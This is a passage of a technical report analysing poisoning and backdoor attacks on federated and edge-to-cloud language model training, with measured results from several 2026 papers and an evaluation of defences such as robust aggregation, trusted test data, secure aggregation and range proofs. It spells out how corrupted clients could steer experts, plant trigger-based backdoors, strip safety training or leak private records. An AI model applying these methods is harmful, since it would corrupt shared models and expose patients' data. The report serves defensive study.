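Souly and colleagues put poisoned documents directly into the language model's training text. In edge-to-cloud training, false text would first have to pass through a small model on a client's device. *DEEPFUSION* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, in which phones and other small devices train their own language models and upload them whole. The server uses the uploaded models to train a model of about 15 billion parameters.

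### How DeepFusion builds one large model

The large model is a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which relates the words of a text to one another, and a feed-forward layer, which then processes each word separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, every block has several feed-forward layers, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a gate in the block picks the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities $p_i$ and combines their outputs $y_i(x)$:

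$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_i\, y_i(x)$$

DeepFusion fills these experts with what the devices have learned:

1. Each device trains a small language model on its private text. It uploads the model once, together with an embedding that summarises the text in a few dozen bytes.
2. The server sorts the devices into $K$ clusters with similar embeddings, one cluster for each expert.
3. It averages the weights of the models in each cluster. The result is the cluster's proxy model.
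4. It takes $K$ copies of a larger base model and trains each copy on public text to imitate one proxy.
5. It assembles the mixture of experts. The feed-forward layers of copy $i$ become expert $i$, and the server averages all other layers over the $K$ copies.
6. It trains the gate and the shared layers on public text, while the experts stay frozen.

The loss in step 4 has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictions}}$$

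The first part rewards the copy for predicting the public text. The other two, weighted by $a$ and $b$, reward it for matching the proxy's internal features and predictions. Because the two models have different architectures, an extra attention module first converts the larger model's features so they can be compared with the proxy's.

Li, Hu and colleagues tested this on medical and financial questions, using 16 to 128 devices that ran models such as GPT-2 and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. With 128 devices, the large model got 92.45 percent of the answer tokens right on the medical questions and 29.22 percent on the financial ones, where many wordings are acceptable. Three other federated methods scored between 92.38 and 92.55 percent on the medical questions and between 28.64 and 28.95 percent on the financial ones.

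One of those three is FedMKT, an earlier method in which a large language model learns from the final predictions of small ones. Its results were almost as good, so an operator could reasonably choose to collect predictions instead of whole models. However, each prediction is a list covering the model's entire vocabulary, and the guarantee behind Cronus would require millions of clients for lists that long.

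All devices in these tests were honest. The comparison also didn't include a large model trained only on the public text, so it doesn't measure how much of the final model's knowledge came from the devices. An operator therefore can't infer from it how readily false knowledge would reach the final model.

### Where false input can enter

An attacker who corrupts a device controls its embedding and its model. The embedding determines which cluster the device joins, and the server has no private text to check it against. The attacker can therefore choose which expert to influence.

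The uploaded model's weights enter a plain average, so one corrupted device can move its cluster's proxy by any amount. Distillation limits the effect on the larger copy, which learns only how the proxy behaves on public text. That text may not include a backdoor's trigger, unless the attacker can add it.

The feature part of the loss is another weakness because it uses squared differences between internal values, which have no upper limit. The text and prediction parts compare probabilities, so each can push the copy's logits for a token by only a limited amount. A proxy with greatly inflated features could therefore dominate the training of its copy (own derivation). The server could prevent this by rescaling the features to a fixed size before comparing them.

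Once the server has assembled the large model, the last training step cannot correct a poisoned expert, because the experts are frozen. The gate can learn to avoid an expert that performs badly on public text, but an expert with a backdoor may perform well on that text.

### Five corrupted devices in 200

Suppose 200 hospitals and clinics take part with one device each, and the large model has 20 experts, each with its own cluster, so a cluster has ten devices on average. An attacker controls five devices, or 2.5 percent of the total. If all five send embeddings typical of lung medicine and are grouped with five honest lung clinics, they make up half of that cluster.

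If the server assigned devices to clusters of ten at random, all five of the attacker's devices would land in the same cluster about twice in a million attempts (own arithmetic). But the attacker can get them into the same cluster by sending five similar embeddings.

The concentration also makes the attack harder to notice, because five corrupted devices working together in a group of ten need only double their change to get all of it into the proxy, while a single one would have to multiply its change by ten (own arithmetic). In the layers that all experts share, the five devices make up only 2.5 percent of the average, or half of one twentieth. Their influence is greatest in the lung expert, so the harm would fall mainly on people who ask about lung disease.

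The attacker might not need to share a cluster with honest devices. K-means clustering tends to give a separate cluster to points far from all others, so five embeddings from an unrelated subject could be assigned a separate expert, and perhaps a single device could too. That expert would matter only if the gate used it, so the attacker would have to make it useful on some public text.

### Robust rules inside a cluster

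The server could replace the average in step 3 with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. These rules work only on models with the same architecture, and Li, Hu and colleagues specify that each cluster contains only one architecture. K-means on the embeddings would not ensure this, so the server presumably separates the architectures before clustering. Clustering also helps the rules in one respect, since clients with similar data should send similar models.

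The drawback is that each cluster has few devices. Li, Hu and colleagues do not state how many experts they used, so the table shows a few possibilities calculated for this report.

| Devices | Experts | Average devices per cluster | Corrupted devices the median tolerates | Corrupted devices Krum tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 8 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 128 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
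| 200 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 | 50 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If the server could compare all 200 models at once, an attacker would need 100 devices to exceed what the median can tolerate. In a cluster of ten, five are enough. Clusters also vary in size, and an attacker can choose a small one or get into one by submitting a rare type of model.

The server can't easily make up for this by comparing clusters, because they are supposed to differ so that each expert has knowledge the others lack. Each expert's knowledge comes from a single cluster, so if that cluster is corrupted, there is no honest majority elsewhere to outvote it.

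### Two corrupted adapters in ten

The available measurements of poisoned federated language models come from a simpler setup, in which all clients and the server use the same model. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied whether corrupted clients can make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Ten clients trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, and the server combined the adapters using FedAvg. Honest clients trained on ordinary conversations, while corrupted clients trained on harmful instructions and answers.

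The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests to which the model gave a safe response. Tao and colleagues measured this by matching known phrases and by asking another language model to judge the responses. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are collections of conversations. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails and MaliciousGen.

| Honest data and harmful data | Phrases, no attack | Phrases, 2 of 10 corrupted | Judge, no attack | Judge, 2 of 10 corrupted |
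|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 90.8 | 60.8 | 75.8 | 20.8 |
| LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 90.6 | 60.2 | 75.8 | 16.0 |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 84.8 | 52.5 | 53.9 | 10.6 |
| WildChat, MaliciousGen | 82.3 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |

According to the judge, two corrupted clients cut the share of safe responses by 43 to 60 percentage points. A general test of answer quality would not have revealed the change, because scores moved by less than half a point on its ten-point scale and in one case went up.

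Robust aggregation rules hardly helped. With three of ten clients corrupted, the judge rated 6 to 15 percent of responses safe under FedAvg, 4 to 21 percent under Multi-Krum and 5 to 11 percent under the trimmed mean. Tao and colleagues conclude that traditional defences fail for adapters, but Krum had almost no chance of working in their test because only three of the ten clients took part in each round. With three adapters and one suspected attacker, Krum's formula compares each adapter with $3-1-2=0$ neighbours. About 71 percent of rounds included at least one corrupted client, and corrupted clients were the majority in 18 percent of rounds (own arithmetic). The rules might do considerably better with 20 or 50 adapters per round.

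Tao and colleagues' own defence is a simple classifier based on how each adapter changes during training. They train it beforehand on examples from simulated honest and corrupted clients. With three corrupted clients, the best version restored the judge's figure to between 51 and 79 percent, close to the level without an attack.

That success depends on the classifier having learned from the same kinds of harmful data that the attackers used, and on every client starting its adapter from the same random values. Tao and colleagues also warn that a classifier trained for one base model may work poorly on another. In DeepFusion, the server would need a separate classifier for every type of small model. The best version of the classifier inspects a second adapter that each client trains only for this purpose, so a client that controls its own software could train the second adapter on clean data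 and poison the first.

### Poisoned text on honest devices

A language model can acquire a backdoor even when every client is honest. Clients such as companies and hospitals often collect text from users or other outsiders, and some of it may be poisoned. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, simulated this with 25 honest clients, with 10 percent of each client's data poisoned. The clients trained adapters for a language model with seven billion parameters. When a question contained the trigger, the backdoored model added a sentence telling the user to click a malicious link.

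They tested four kinds of trigger on four sets of questions, giving 16 combinations. The table shows attack success in percent for six of them, including the main exceptions.

| Questions and trigger | No defence | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA, rare letter strings | 98.1 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| FreebaseQA, rare letter strings | 78.2 | 74.2 | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| FreebaseQA, an added sentence | 94.3 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
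| FreebaseQA, words in several places | 48.0 | 13.2 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| CoQA, biblical style | 99.8 | 99.2 | 22.1 | 99.6 |
| NQ, biblical style | 99.3 | 18.9 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

Attack success was above 90 percent in 12 of the 16 combinations under Krum, 12 under the median, 13 under the trimmed mean and 13 with no defence.

This is expected, because every client's adapter contains the backdoor and none stands out. The result therefore does not show how well the rules stop a few corrupted clients, but it does show that an operator who verifies every participant could still end up with a backdoored model. The low figures for the biblical style on NQ are harder to explain, and Zhao and colleagues do not discuss them.

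The ProtegoFed defence works on the clients' data instead of their adapters. Each client computes how every training example would change the model, then groups the examples by effect to find a group with unusual effects. It sends the centre of its largest group to the server, which combines the centres and returns a reference point for clean data. The clients then discard examples that do not belong with it. This reduced attack success to zero in all 16 combinations.

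Clients could do this before training a small model for DeepFusion, whatever the server does later. However, the clients' centres are comparable only if computed with the same model, so each type of small model would need its own reference point. The defence also relies on clients to run it honestly, so a corrupted client can simply skip it.

### Random targets and perplexity

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured general damage to language models when up to 40 percent of clients were corrupted. The 200 clients trained complete models from scratch, with 20 taking part in each round. Corrupted clients kept their texts but replaced every prediction target with a random token.

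The usual measure for this is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The table shows the results for a GPT-style model trained on Wikipedia articles and a LLaMA-style model trained on posts from a programming forum. The percentages for the LLaMA-style model were calculated for this report.

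| Rule | GPT-style, no attack | GPT-style, 40% corrupted | Rise | LLaMA-style, no attack | LLaMA-style, 40% corrupted | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1,243 | 1,591 | 28% | 213 | 287 | 35% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1,485 | 1,751 | 18% | 219 | 255 | 16% |
| Trimmed mean | 1,242 | 1,689 | 36% | 213 | 255 | 19% |
| Multi-Krum | 1,242 | 1,450 | 17% | 213 | 229 | 7% |
| FedLNS | 1,247 | 1,282 | 3% | 213 | 217 | 2% |

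The percentages for the GPT-style model can mislead because each compares a rule's result under attack with the same rule's result without one. The median's result rose less than FedAvg's, but it started from a much worse value and ended at 1,751, compared with 1,591 for FedAvg. The trimmed mean also ended worse than FedAvg. Both rules also ended worse than FedAvg on a third, BERT-style model, but better on the LLaMA-style model. Multi-Krum was better than FedAvg on all three models.

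A perplexity above 1,200 is very high, since usable language models usually score in the tens or lower on ordinary text. The GPT-style model had learned little even without an attack, so an attack could do little further damage. Random targets are also a weak form of poisoning, like random labels for photographs. However, the 40 percent of clients that were corrupted is a share of the whole population, so the number among the 20 chosen clients varied by round. In about 40 percent of rounds (own arithmetic), nine or more of them were corrupted, which exceeds Krum's limit of eight and the eight values that the trimmed mean discards at each end.

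Li, Park and colleagues' own method, FedLNS, examines only the parameters of the model's normalisation layers, which rescale values between other layers. The server stores each client's latest changes to these parameters, compares new changes with the stored set, and drops the group that deviates more. The tests did not include attackers who imitate honest changes in these layers while poisoning the rest of the model. If each device uploads only one model, as in DeepFusion, the server would also have no earlier rounds for comparison.

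### Leaked records

Poisoning can expose private data as well as corrupt a model's answers. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine honest clients and one corrupted client under FedAvg. The honest clients' data contained 100 target secrets, such as social security and credit card numbers, which the corrupted client had never seen.

Al Mamun and colleagues counted a secret as exposed if the final model assigned it a probability above 50 percent when given the surrounding text. The attack raised the share of secrets exposed from 0 to 7 percent, depending on the model, to 83 to 100 percent. The nine models ranged from 82 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones used adapters.

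Average scores on six standard tests changed by at most 0.6 percentage points for eight of the models. The exception was a one-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average fell from 52.8 to 49.0 percent. In a separate test on models that read images, corrupting one client in ten exposed most of the targeted numbers on medical forms held by other clients.

The ten hospitals joined a federation so that patient records would stay on their own computers. One corrupted member could make the shared model reveal those records, which could be worse for the hospitals than a less accurate model.

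### What could reach a larger model

None of these five papers tests whether corrupted small models can poison a larger language model. DeepFusion has a larger central model, but its experiments, including the comparison with FedMKT, use only honest devices. The other four study attacks or poisoned data in federations where all participants train the same model. Their results apply most directly to the averaging step inside a DeepFusion cluster, and less to the distillation that follows.

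Poisoned text on honest devices seems the most likely attack to reach the proxy. It affects each small model before upload, so the cluster's average should keep a backdoor that most of its members share. Whether the larger model learns the backdoor depends on the public text. Rare letter strings used as triggers may never occur there, but a biblical style might, since public collections contain religious texts. If the server trains the larger model on such passages, that model would copy the proxy's poisoned answers to them.

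A proxy's loss of safety training could spread to the larger model in a similar way. If the public text includes harmful requests, a corrupted proxy's answers would teach the larger model to comply with them. The larger model would have little opportunity to learn this from text that contains only medical exam questions. Subliminal learning could still transfer some of this behaviour through harmless text, but the effect is weak between different base models. Tao and colleagues' figures of 43 to 60 points should therefore not serve as an estimate for DeepFusion.

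The perplexity figures are even less transferable to DeepFusion, because Li, Park and colleagues averaged models trained from scratch over 200 rounds. DeepFusion averages each small model once, then trains the larger copy partly on correct public text. That text should counteract random errors from the proxy, but perhaps not a consistent falsehood about a subject the text rarely covers.

The leak of private records is the least likely to carry over in the same form. In Al Mamun and colleagues' test, honest clients repeatedly trained a shared model that the attacker had already influenced. In DeepFusion, an honest hospital trains alone and uploads its model once, so a corrupted device cannot affect that training. Designs that send the central model or its adapter back to clients every round lack this protection.

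## Checking contributions without seeing the data

If five of the ten devices in a DeepFusion cluster are corrupted, comparing the ten with one another can't show which five are honest. A server with some trusted data can test each contribution against that data instead, so it doesn't need an honest majority. However, it has to see each one separately, which several common privacy techniques are designed to prevent.

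### Using clients only where the server fails

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *FEDGEMS*, had small networks (ResNet-11 in the main experiments, with 16 clients) teach a larger central model, ResNet-56. Their public set has correct labels. For each public image, the server does one of three things:

1. If the central model classifies the image correctly, the server trains it on the correct label and stores its logits.
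2. If the model is wrong now but was right in an earlier round, the server trains it on the correct label and the stored logits.
3. If the model has never been right, the server asks the clients. It ignores every client that also gets the image wrong, and combines the logits of the others with more weight for confident ones.

A corrupted client that passes the check can't flip a label, because every passing client ranks the correct class first, and so does any weighted average of their logits (own derivation). The client can still falsify the scores of the other classes, for instance by scoring "lorry" above "dog" for an image of a cat.

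The confidence weights let one client dominate the others, but only if it is almost certain of the correct answer, which leaves it little room to submit a false prediction. The weights are proportional to $e^{1/H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of a client's prediction, so a client with an entropy of 0.1 would get 99.5 percent of the weight against fifteen clients with an entropy of 0.5 (own arithmetic).

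Cheng and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10, with uneven data and mixed client architectures. Two of the attacks falsify one client's message per round, one by a large amount and the other by the small shifts used in the "little is enough" attack. The third falsifies two clients' messages per round. FedGEM is the same design without the selection rule, so it averages all clients' logits. The table shows accuracy in percent.

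| Method and model measured | No attack | One client, large shift | One client, small shifts | Two clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGEMS, central model | 88.0 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| FedGEM, central model | 87.1 | 55.9 | 74.9 | 85.2 |
| FedGEMS, clients | 84.2 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Cronus, clients | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 53.7 |

The FedGEM row is rare direct evidence that a small corrupted model can poison a larger central one. The central model lost 31 points with a single corrupted client per round, which fits the earlier calculations for averaged logits.

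FedGEMS withstood the attacks, but its clients contributed little. The server reached 84.0 percent accuracy by training alone on its 25,000 labelled public images, and the clients added only about four percentage points. As training went on, the number of images on which the server consulted clients fell to zero. An operator with that many labels could ignore the clients, while the university could not use the method because it has no scans.

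Cronus also withstood these attacks without using labels. It has no central model, so only its clients can be compared with those of FedGEMS. The 30-point accuracy gap between the two groups of clients is weak evidence about the filters, because FedGEM's clients reached 80.1 percent without a filter.

### Sorting clients by accuracy or loss

*FedTKD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses labelled public data to decide which clients to keep. The server trains a model on the public set and measures, for each class, how closely each client's logits match that model's. This gives ten numbers per client for CIFAR-10. A clustering algorithm uses these numbers to split the clients into two groups, and the server keeps the group that classifies the public images more accurately. It then removes any remaining client whose accuracy is well below average.

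About half the clients were corrupted in the tests. They moved the highest score to a random class on half the images, trained on noisy data, or raised several wrong scores almost to the level of the highest. In the first round, the method identified the clients that altered scores, but it needed up to six rounds to identify those that trained on noisy data. A one-shot design like FedOL would not have that many rounds.

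With ten clients on CIFAR-10, the clients' average accuracy was 59.2 percent without an attack and 54.1 to 58.9 percent under the three attacks. FedMD, which takes a plain average, scored 56.0 percent without an attack and 51.2 to 53.7 percent under attack. Chen and colleagues also report nearly 100 percent accuracy for the combined logits, but they measured it on the public images whose labels the server had used in training, so it doesn't show how accurate the logits would be on new images. They report no test accuracy for the central model.

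The algorithm always splits clients into two groups, so it discards some clients even when all are honest. Discarding them did not noticeably reduce average accuracy in the tests, but an average can hide harm to rare groups.

In FedGreed, the server needs complete models. Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, describe a simple procedure:

1. The server measures the loss of every client's model on trusted data and ranks the models from best to worst.
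2. It starts with the best model.
3. It averages in the next model on the list. If the loss falls, it keeps the new average and repeats this step. Otherwise it stops and uses the previous average.

The result is always at least as good on the server's data as the best honest client's model, no matter how many clients are corrupted. The server doesn't need to know in advance how many are corrupted.

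The table shows accuracy in percent with ten clients that all used the same architecture. In the label attack, corrupted clients trained on systematically wrong labels. In the noise attack, they added random numbers to their parameters.

| Data set and split | Attack | Corrupted | FedGreed | Multi-Krum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mildly uneven | Labels | 3 | 63.2 | 49.7 | 53.8 |
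| CIFAR-10, mildly uneven | Labels | 5 | 61.6 | 22.7 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10, mildly uneven | Labels | 8 | 52.5 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10, mildly uneven | Noise | 8 | 32.8 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | Noise | 3 | 10.2 | 23.8 | 10.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, very uneven | Noise | 3 | 19.4 | 79.8 | 17.2 |

FedGreed did much better than the other rules when most clients were corrupted but data were fairly similar across clients. When data were very uneven across clients, it could fail completely. An honest client's model trained on only two or three classes scores badly on a test set with all ten, so a noisy model may score just as well. Accuracy fell below 20 percent in seven of the nine tests with noise and very uneven data, though Kritharakis and colleagues call this vulnerability rare.

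The experiments did not include backdoors or attackers who cooperate. A backdoored model could well rank first, since a backdoor doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on clean images.

### Comparing directions with a trusted update

FLTrust needs far less data. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a "root dataset" of about 100 clean examples. In each round, the server trains on it as if it were a client, which produces a trusted update $g_0$. It then measures the cosine $c_i$ of the angle between $g_0$ and each client's update $g_i$. The cosine is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server combines the updates as follows:

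$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(c_j,0)}\;\sum_i \max(c_i,0)\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

The server gives no weight to an update that points away from its own trusted update. It rescales all the others to the length of its own, so a client can't gain influence by sending a very large update.

Cao and colleagues report that a network trained with FLTrust on handwritten digits had an error rate of 4 percent, even when 60 percent of clients were corrupted and the attack was designed to defeat FLTrust. Federated averaging had the same error rate with no attacker. FLTrust also resisted attack in *XFED*.

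Their theorem covers any number of corrupted clients, but it assumes a strongly convex loss and root data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Its error term grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ the number of root examples. For a model with 100 times as many parameters, the server would need about 100 times as many root examples to keep the same guarantee (own arithmetic). The good results with 100 examples are therefore experimental, and they come from federations where every client trains the same network.

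An attacker can also exploit the trust scores. Suppose nine honest updates each have a cosine of 0.2 with the server's update, because the clients' data differ from the small root dataset. A corrupted client that knows the server's direction could send an update with a cosine of 0.7, which would still point well away from the server's update. That client would get 28 percent of the weight, instead of the 10 percent it would get if all ten clients were weighted equally (own calculation).

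Yang, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *A federated learning attack method based on edge collaboration via cloud*, object to FLTrust on much the same grounds. Their attack looks for updates that deviate as far as possible from the trusted direction without being eliminated. They report that it reduced accuracy by 20 percent and ran hundreds of times faster than the adaptive attack Cao and colleagues used. The earlier attack may therefore have fallen short of the worst case, so FLTrust's results against it do not reliably show what a better attacker could do.

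| Method | Trusted data in the tests | What the server must see from each client | Corrupted clients tested | Different architectures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGEMS | 25,000 labelled images | Predictions on the public set | 1 or 2 per round | Yes |
| FedTKD | 5,000 labelled images (CIFAR-10) | Predictions on the public set | About half | Yes |
| FedGreed | 5,000 labelled images (CIFAR-10) | The whole model | Up to 8 of 10 | No |
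| FLTrust | Under 100 examples | The parameter update | Up to 60 percent | No |

A server could apply FedGreed's ranking to edge models with different architectures, since it can measure any model's loss. It would then have to average the models' predictions instead of their parameters. This combination would suit DeepFusion, but Kritharakis and colleagues did not try it.

### What a clean test set misses

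A test set reveals errors only on the kinds of input it contains. Besides backdoors, it misses false information about a disease that doesn't appear in the trusted X-rays, and updates designed to make the central model reveal patients' records.

Checking leaves the most untested when the server accepts a complete model, because a few thousand test images cover only a small part of what the model does. If the server accepts only predictions, it can check the same predictions it trains on. But checking all of them, as FedGEMS does, requires labels for the whole public set.

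The university might instead have a radiologist secretly label 500 public X-rays as a spot check. If an honest hospital's model is right 80 percent of the time, its score on these X-rays would vary by about 1.8 points by chance. A corrupted hospital that lies only about patients with pacemakers, who appear in one X-ray in a hundred, would lower its score by at most 0.8 points (own arithmetic). The spot check would catch a hospital that lies often, but not this one. A separate test on pacemaker X-rays might catch it, but the university would have to think of testing for pacemakers.

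### When the server sees only a sum

All of these tests need each client's message, which may itself reveal private records. Secure aggregation hides it. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals want to send 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, and their secret numbers are 40, 15 and 22:

- Hospital A sends 0.7 + 40 + 15 = 55.7.
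- Hospital B sends 0.8 − 40 + 22 = −17.2.
- Hospital C sends 0.1 − 15 − 22 = −36.9.

The server adds these up and gets the correct total, 1.6, but learns nothing else about any one hospital. Practical systems use much larger numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so each message looks random.

The server can't rank clients or calculate trust scores from only the sum of their contributions. It could test the average on trusted data and reject the whole round if the result is bad. But if 5 percent of clients are corrupted, a random group of ten contains no corrupted clients only 60 percent of the time, and a group of 100 only 0.6 percent (own arithmetic).

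Secure aggregation also removes the main advantage of sending probabilities, because the server can't check that a client's numbers lie between 0 and 1 if it can't see them. Suppose nine honest hospitals assign pneumonia probabilities that add up to 7.2. A tenth can send −6.2, which makes the total 1.0 and the average 0.1. The server would conclude that the patient probably does not have pneumonia.

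### Range proofs and small groups

A range proof lets the server enforce limits on a client's numbers without seeing them. The client sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the numbers while keeping them hidden, and a proof that each one lies in an agreed interval. The server rejects the message if the proof fails. For soft predictions, the client would prove that every entry is between 0 and 1 and that the entries in each prediction sum to 1.

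A range proof doesn't show that a contribution is correct. A hospital that assigns probability 1 to the wrong diagnosis would pass, and so would a "little is enough" attack on parameters. For parameters, the operator also has to choose a limit, and a low one would exclude honest clients with unusual data. FLTrust suggests a sensible limit, which is the length of an update that the server has trained on its own data.

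Range proofs take more work as the number of values grows. In FedOL each client sends 500,000 probabilities and would have to prove a range for each one. Ten hospitals that label 5,000 X-rays with three diagnoses would need only 15,000 proofs each. Range proofs are therefore more practical for shared predictions than for millions of parameters.

Alternatively, the server can run secure aggregation separately in small groups. It then sees one average per group, and can take the median of these averages or test each average on trusted data. This is essentially bucketing. The table shows an example with 100 clients, based on our own arithmetic.

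| Clients per group | Groups | Clients among which each message is hidden | Corrupted clients the median always tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 (no protection) | 49 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Larger groups protect privacy better but tolerate fewer attackers, because one corrupted client can spoil its whole group. If 100 clients, ten of them corrupted, are randomly split into 20 groups of five, about eight groups contain at least one corrupted client. In about one round in ten, all ten corrupted clients land in different groups, so they can spoil half the groups and defeat the median (own arithmetic). Small groups are also less private than they look if some members reveal their contributions to the server.

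With ten hospitals, neither goal is easy to reach. Five groups of two would tolerate two corrupted hospitals, but each hospital's message would be combined with only one other to hide it. If the hospitals send probabilities, range proofs seem the better choice, because averaging probabilities already limits how much one or two hospitals can change the result.

### Noise that hides false reports

Local differential privacy protects clients in a different way. Each client adds random noise before sending anything, so that no message depends strongly on any one record. Formally, for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ in a single record and any possible message $y$,

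$$\Pr[M(x)=y]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

where $M$ is the client's randomised procedure. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, attacked three systems of this kind. One of them, LDP-FL, shows particularly clearly why noise helps a liar. Suppose a parameter $w$ must lie within a distance $r$ of a centre $c$. The client never sends $w$. It sends one of two values,

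$$c \;\pm\; r\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average come out at $w$. At ε = 0.75, the two values lie 2.8$r$ from the centre. An honest client whose parameter is at the upper limit sends the higher value only 68 percent of the time, so it shifts the total by $r$ on average. A corrupted client can send the higher value every time and shift the total by 2.8$r$. At ε = 0.1 it would shift it by 20$r$ (own arithmetic). No single message gives the client away, because honest clients send the same two values.

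The noise also makes the tests described above unreliable. Wang and colleagues point out that a server can't meaningfully measure the accuracy or size of an update that consists of two values chosen partly at random, so they used Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean as defences instead. But noise also increases the differences between honest updates, which makes a false update harder to detect.

In the experiments, 20 clients trained the same network as the server, and Multi-Krum was set to tolerate eight corrupted clients. In two of the three systems, three corrupted clients were enough to raise the error above 60 percent, and four raised it to nearly 80 percent. These attackers could see the honest clients' messages. They kept their updates no farther from the centre than the nearest honest update, and could all send the same vector. Simpler attacks with three corrupted clients raised Multi-Krum's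 error on clothing pictures by at most about eight percentage points.

The damage was worse with more noise. At ε = 0.75, one or two corrupted clients in twenty seriously harmed training in those two systems, even under robust rules. The noise itself may have caused part of the damage. LDP-FL trained stably at ε = 0.674 and failed at 0.673, so even a weak attack could make a model near such a limit collapse.

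Most of the main tests of those two systems used much weaker privacy, with ε at 13 or 85. Even at 13, the two probabilities in the definition can differ by a factor of up to about 440,000 (own arithmetic). An operator who wants strong formal privacy should therefore expect more vulnerability than these tests show.

However, a 2022 study by Mohammad Naseri and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that differential privacy can reduce backdoors. Some of this reduction may come from limiting the size of each update, which many differentially private systems do before adding noise. But if the clients apply the limit themselves, a corrupted client can skip it.

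### Apple's device votes

In April 2025, Apple described a system in which devices send something much smaller than a model. Apple wants realistic emails to improve its text features but does not collect its users' emails. It generates many synthetic messages and sends their embeddings to devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the embeddings with a small sample of recent emails, picks the closest synthetic message, and reports its choice with differential privacy. Apple learns which messages are chosen most often across devices and can then use those messages to create training or test data.

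A false vote can make a synthetic message look more typical than it is, but it can't add a new one, so an attacker couldn't plant a trigger phrase unless a message on Apple's list already contained it. False votes would probably leave the training set with too many emails on some topics or in some styles, which might make summaries worse for other users.

Noise can amplify these votes too. In the simplest scheme, a device reports its true choice with a fixed probability and otherwise picks another of the $k$ options at random. The server corrects the totals for this. A corrupted device that always reports the same option then counts, on average, as

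$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+k-2}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

honest votes (own derivation). Suppose 100,000 devices choose among 1,000 messages with ε = 4. Fifty corrupted devices would add about 980 votes to a message, when the average message gets 100 and random error is about 200. Apple may use a scheme with a smaller effect, and these numbers are invented for illustration. Still, "one device, one vote" does not necessarily hold once the server corrects for noise.

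### One attacker, many clients

All limits on the corrupted fraction assume that an attacker can't simply register more clients. If $N$ honest clients take part, an attacker needs

$$\frac{\alpha N}{1-\alpha}$$

fake ones to reach a fraction α. Against nine honest hospitals, one fake hospital is enough for 10 percent. Against a million phones it takes about 111,000 fake ones, which is a lot of hardware but perhaps not a lot of software if each "phone" is just a program on a rented server.

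Cao and colleagues include fake clients in their threat model. Tests against trusted data offer some protection from fake clients, because they can work without an honest majority, as FedGreed did on mildly uneven data. Range proofs don't help, since every fake client can send a valid message. Secure aggregation makes fake clients harder to notice, because the server can't see that thousands of clients have sent the same update.

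Device attestation makes fake clients more expensive because the attacker needs a real phone for each one. A chip in the phone holds a secret key from the manufacturer and uses it to sign a statement that the phone is genuine and runs approved software. At 100 dollars each, 111,000 phones would cost about 11 million dollars (own arithmetic), although an attacker who controls phones infected with malware would pay much less.

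Attestation can't verify the training data, so a genuine phone running the correct software will still train on mislabelled photographs if its owner stores them on it. Attestation also excludes older devices and makes the operator depend on the manufacturer. None of the works above measures how many fake clients it keeps out in practice. For a group of ten hospitals, a signed contract and a phone call would probably be more effective than attestation.

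Participation limits prevent one verified device from contributing repeatedly. They matter most in designs such as FedEEC, where every client adds its own training examples. However, they leave a defence such as ExpGuard with less history to use. To enforce a limit, the server must also recognise returning devices, which users may not want. A separate service could check each device's identity and issue anonymous single-use tokens, so that the training server can confirm that a client is entitled to take part without identifying the device.

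Random sampling stops attackers from choosing when they take part, but it doesn't reduce their average share, and a small sample can by chance contain a much larger share. If 5 percent of registered clients are corrupted, a sample of ten contains at least 20 percent corrupted clients in about 9 percent of rounds. With a sample of 100, this happens about once in ten million rounds (own arithmetic). Large samples don't help if the rule's limit is close to the actual corrupted fraction, as in the *XFED* tests that drew 100 clients from 10,000. An operator who samples clients should therefore set the rule to tolerate clearly more corrupted clients than the expected average.
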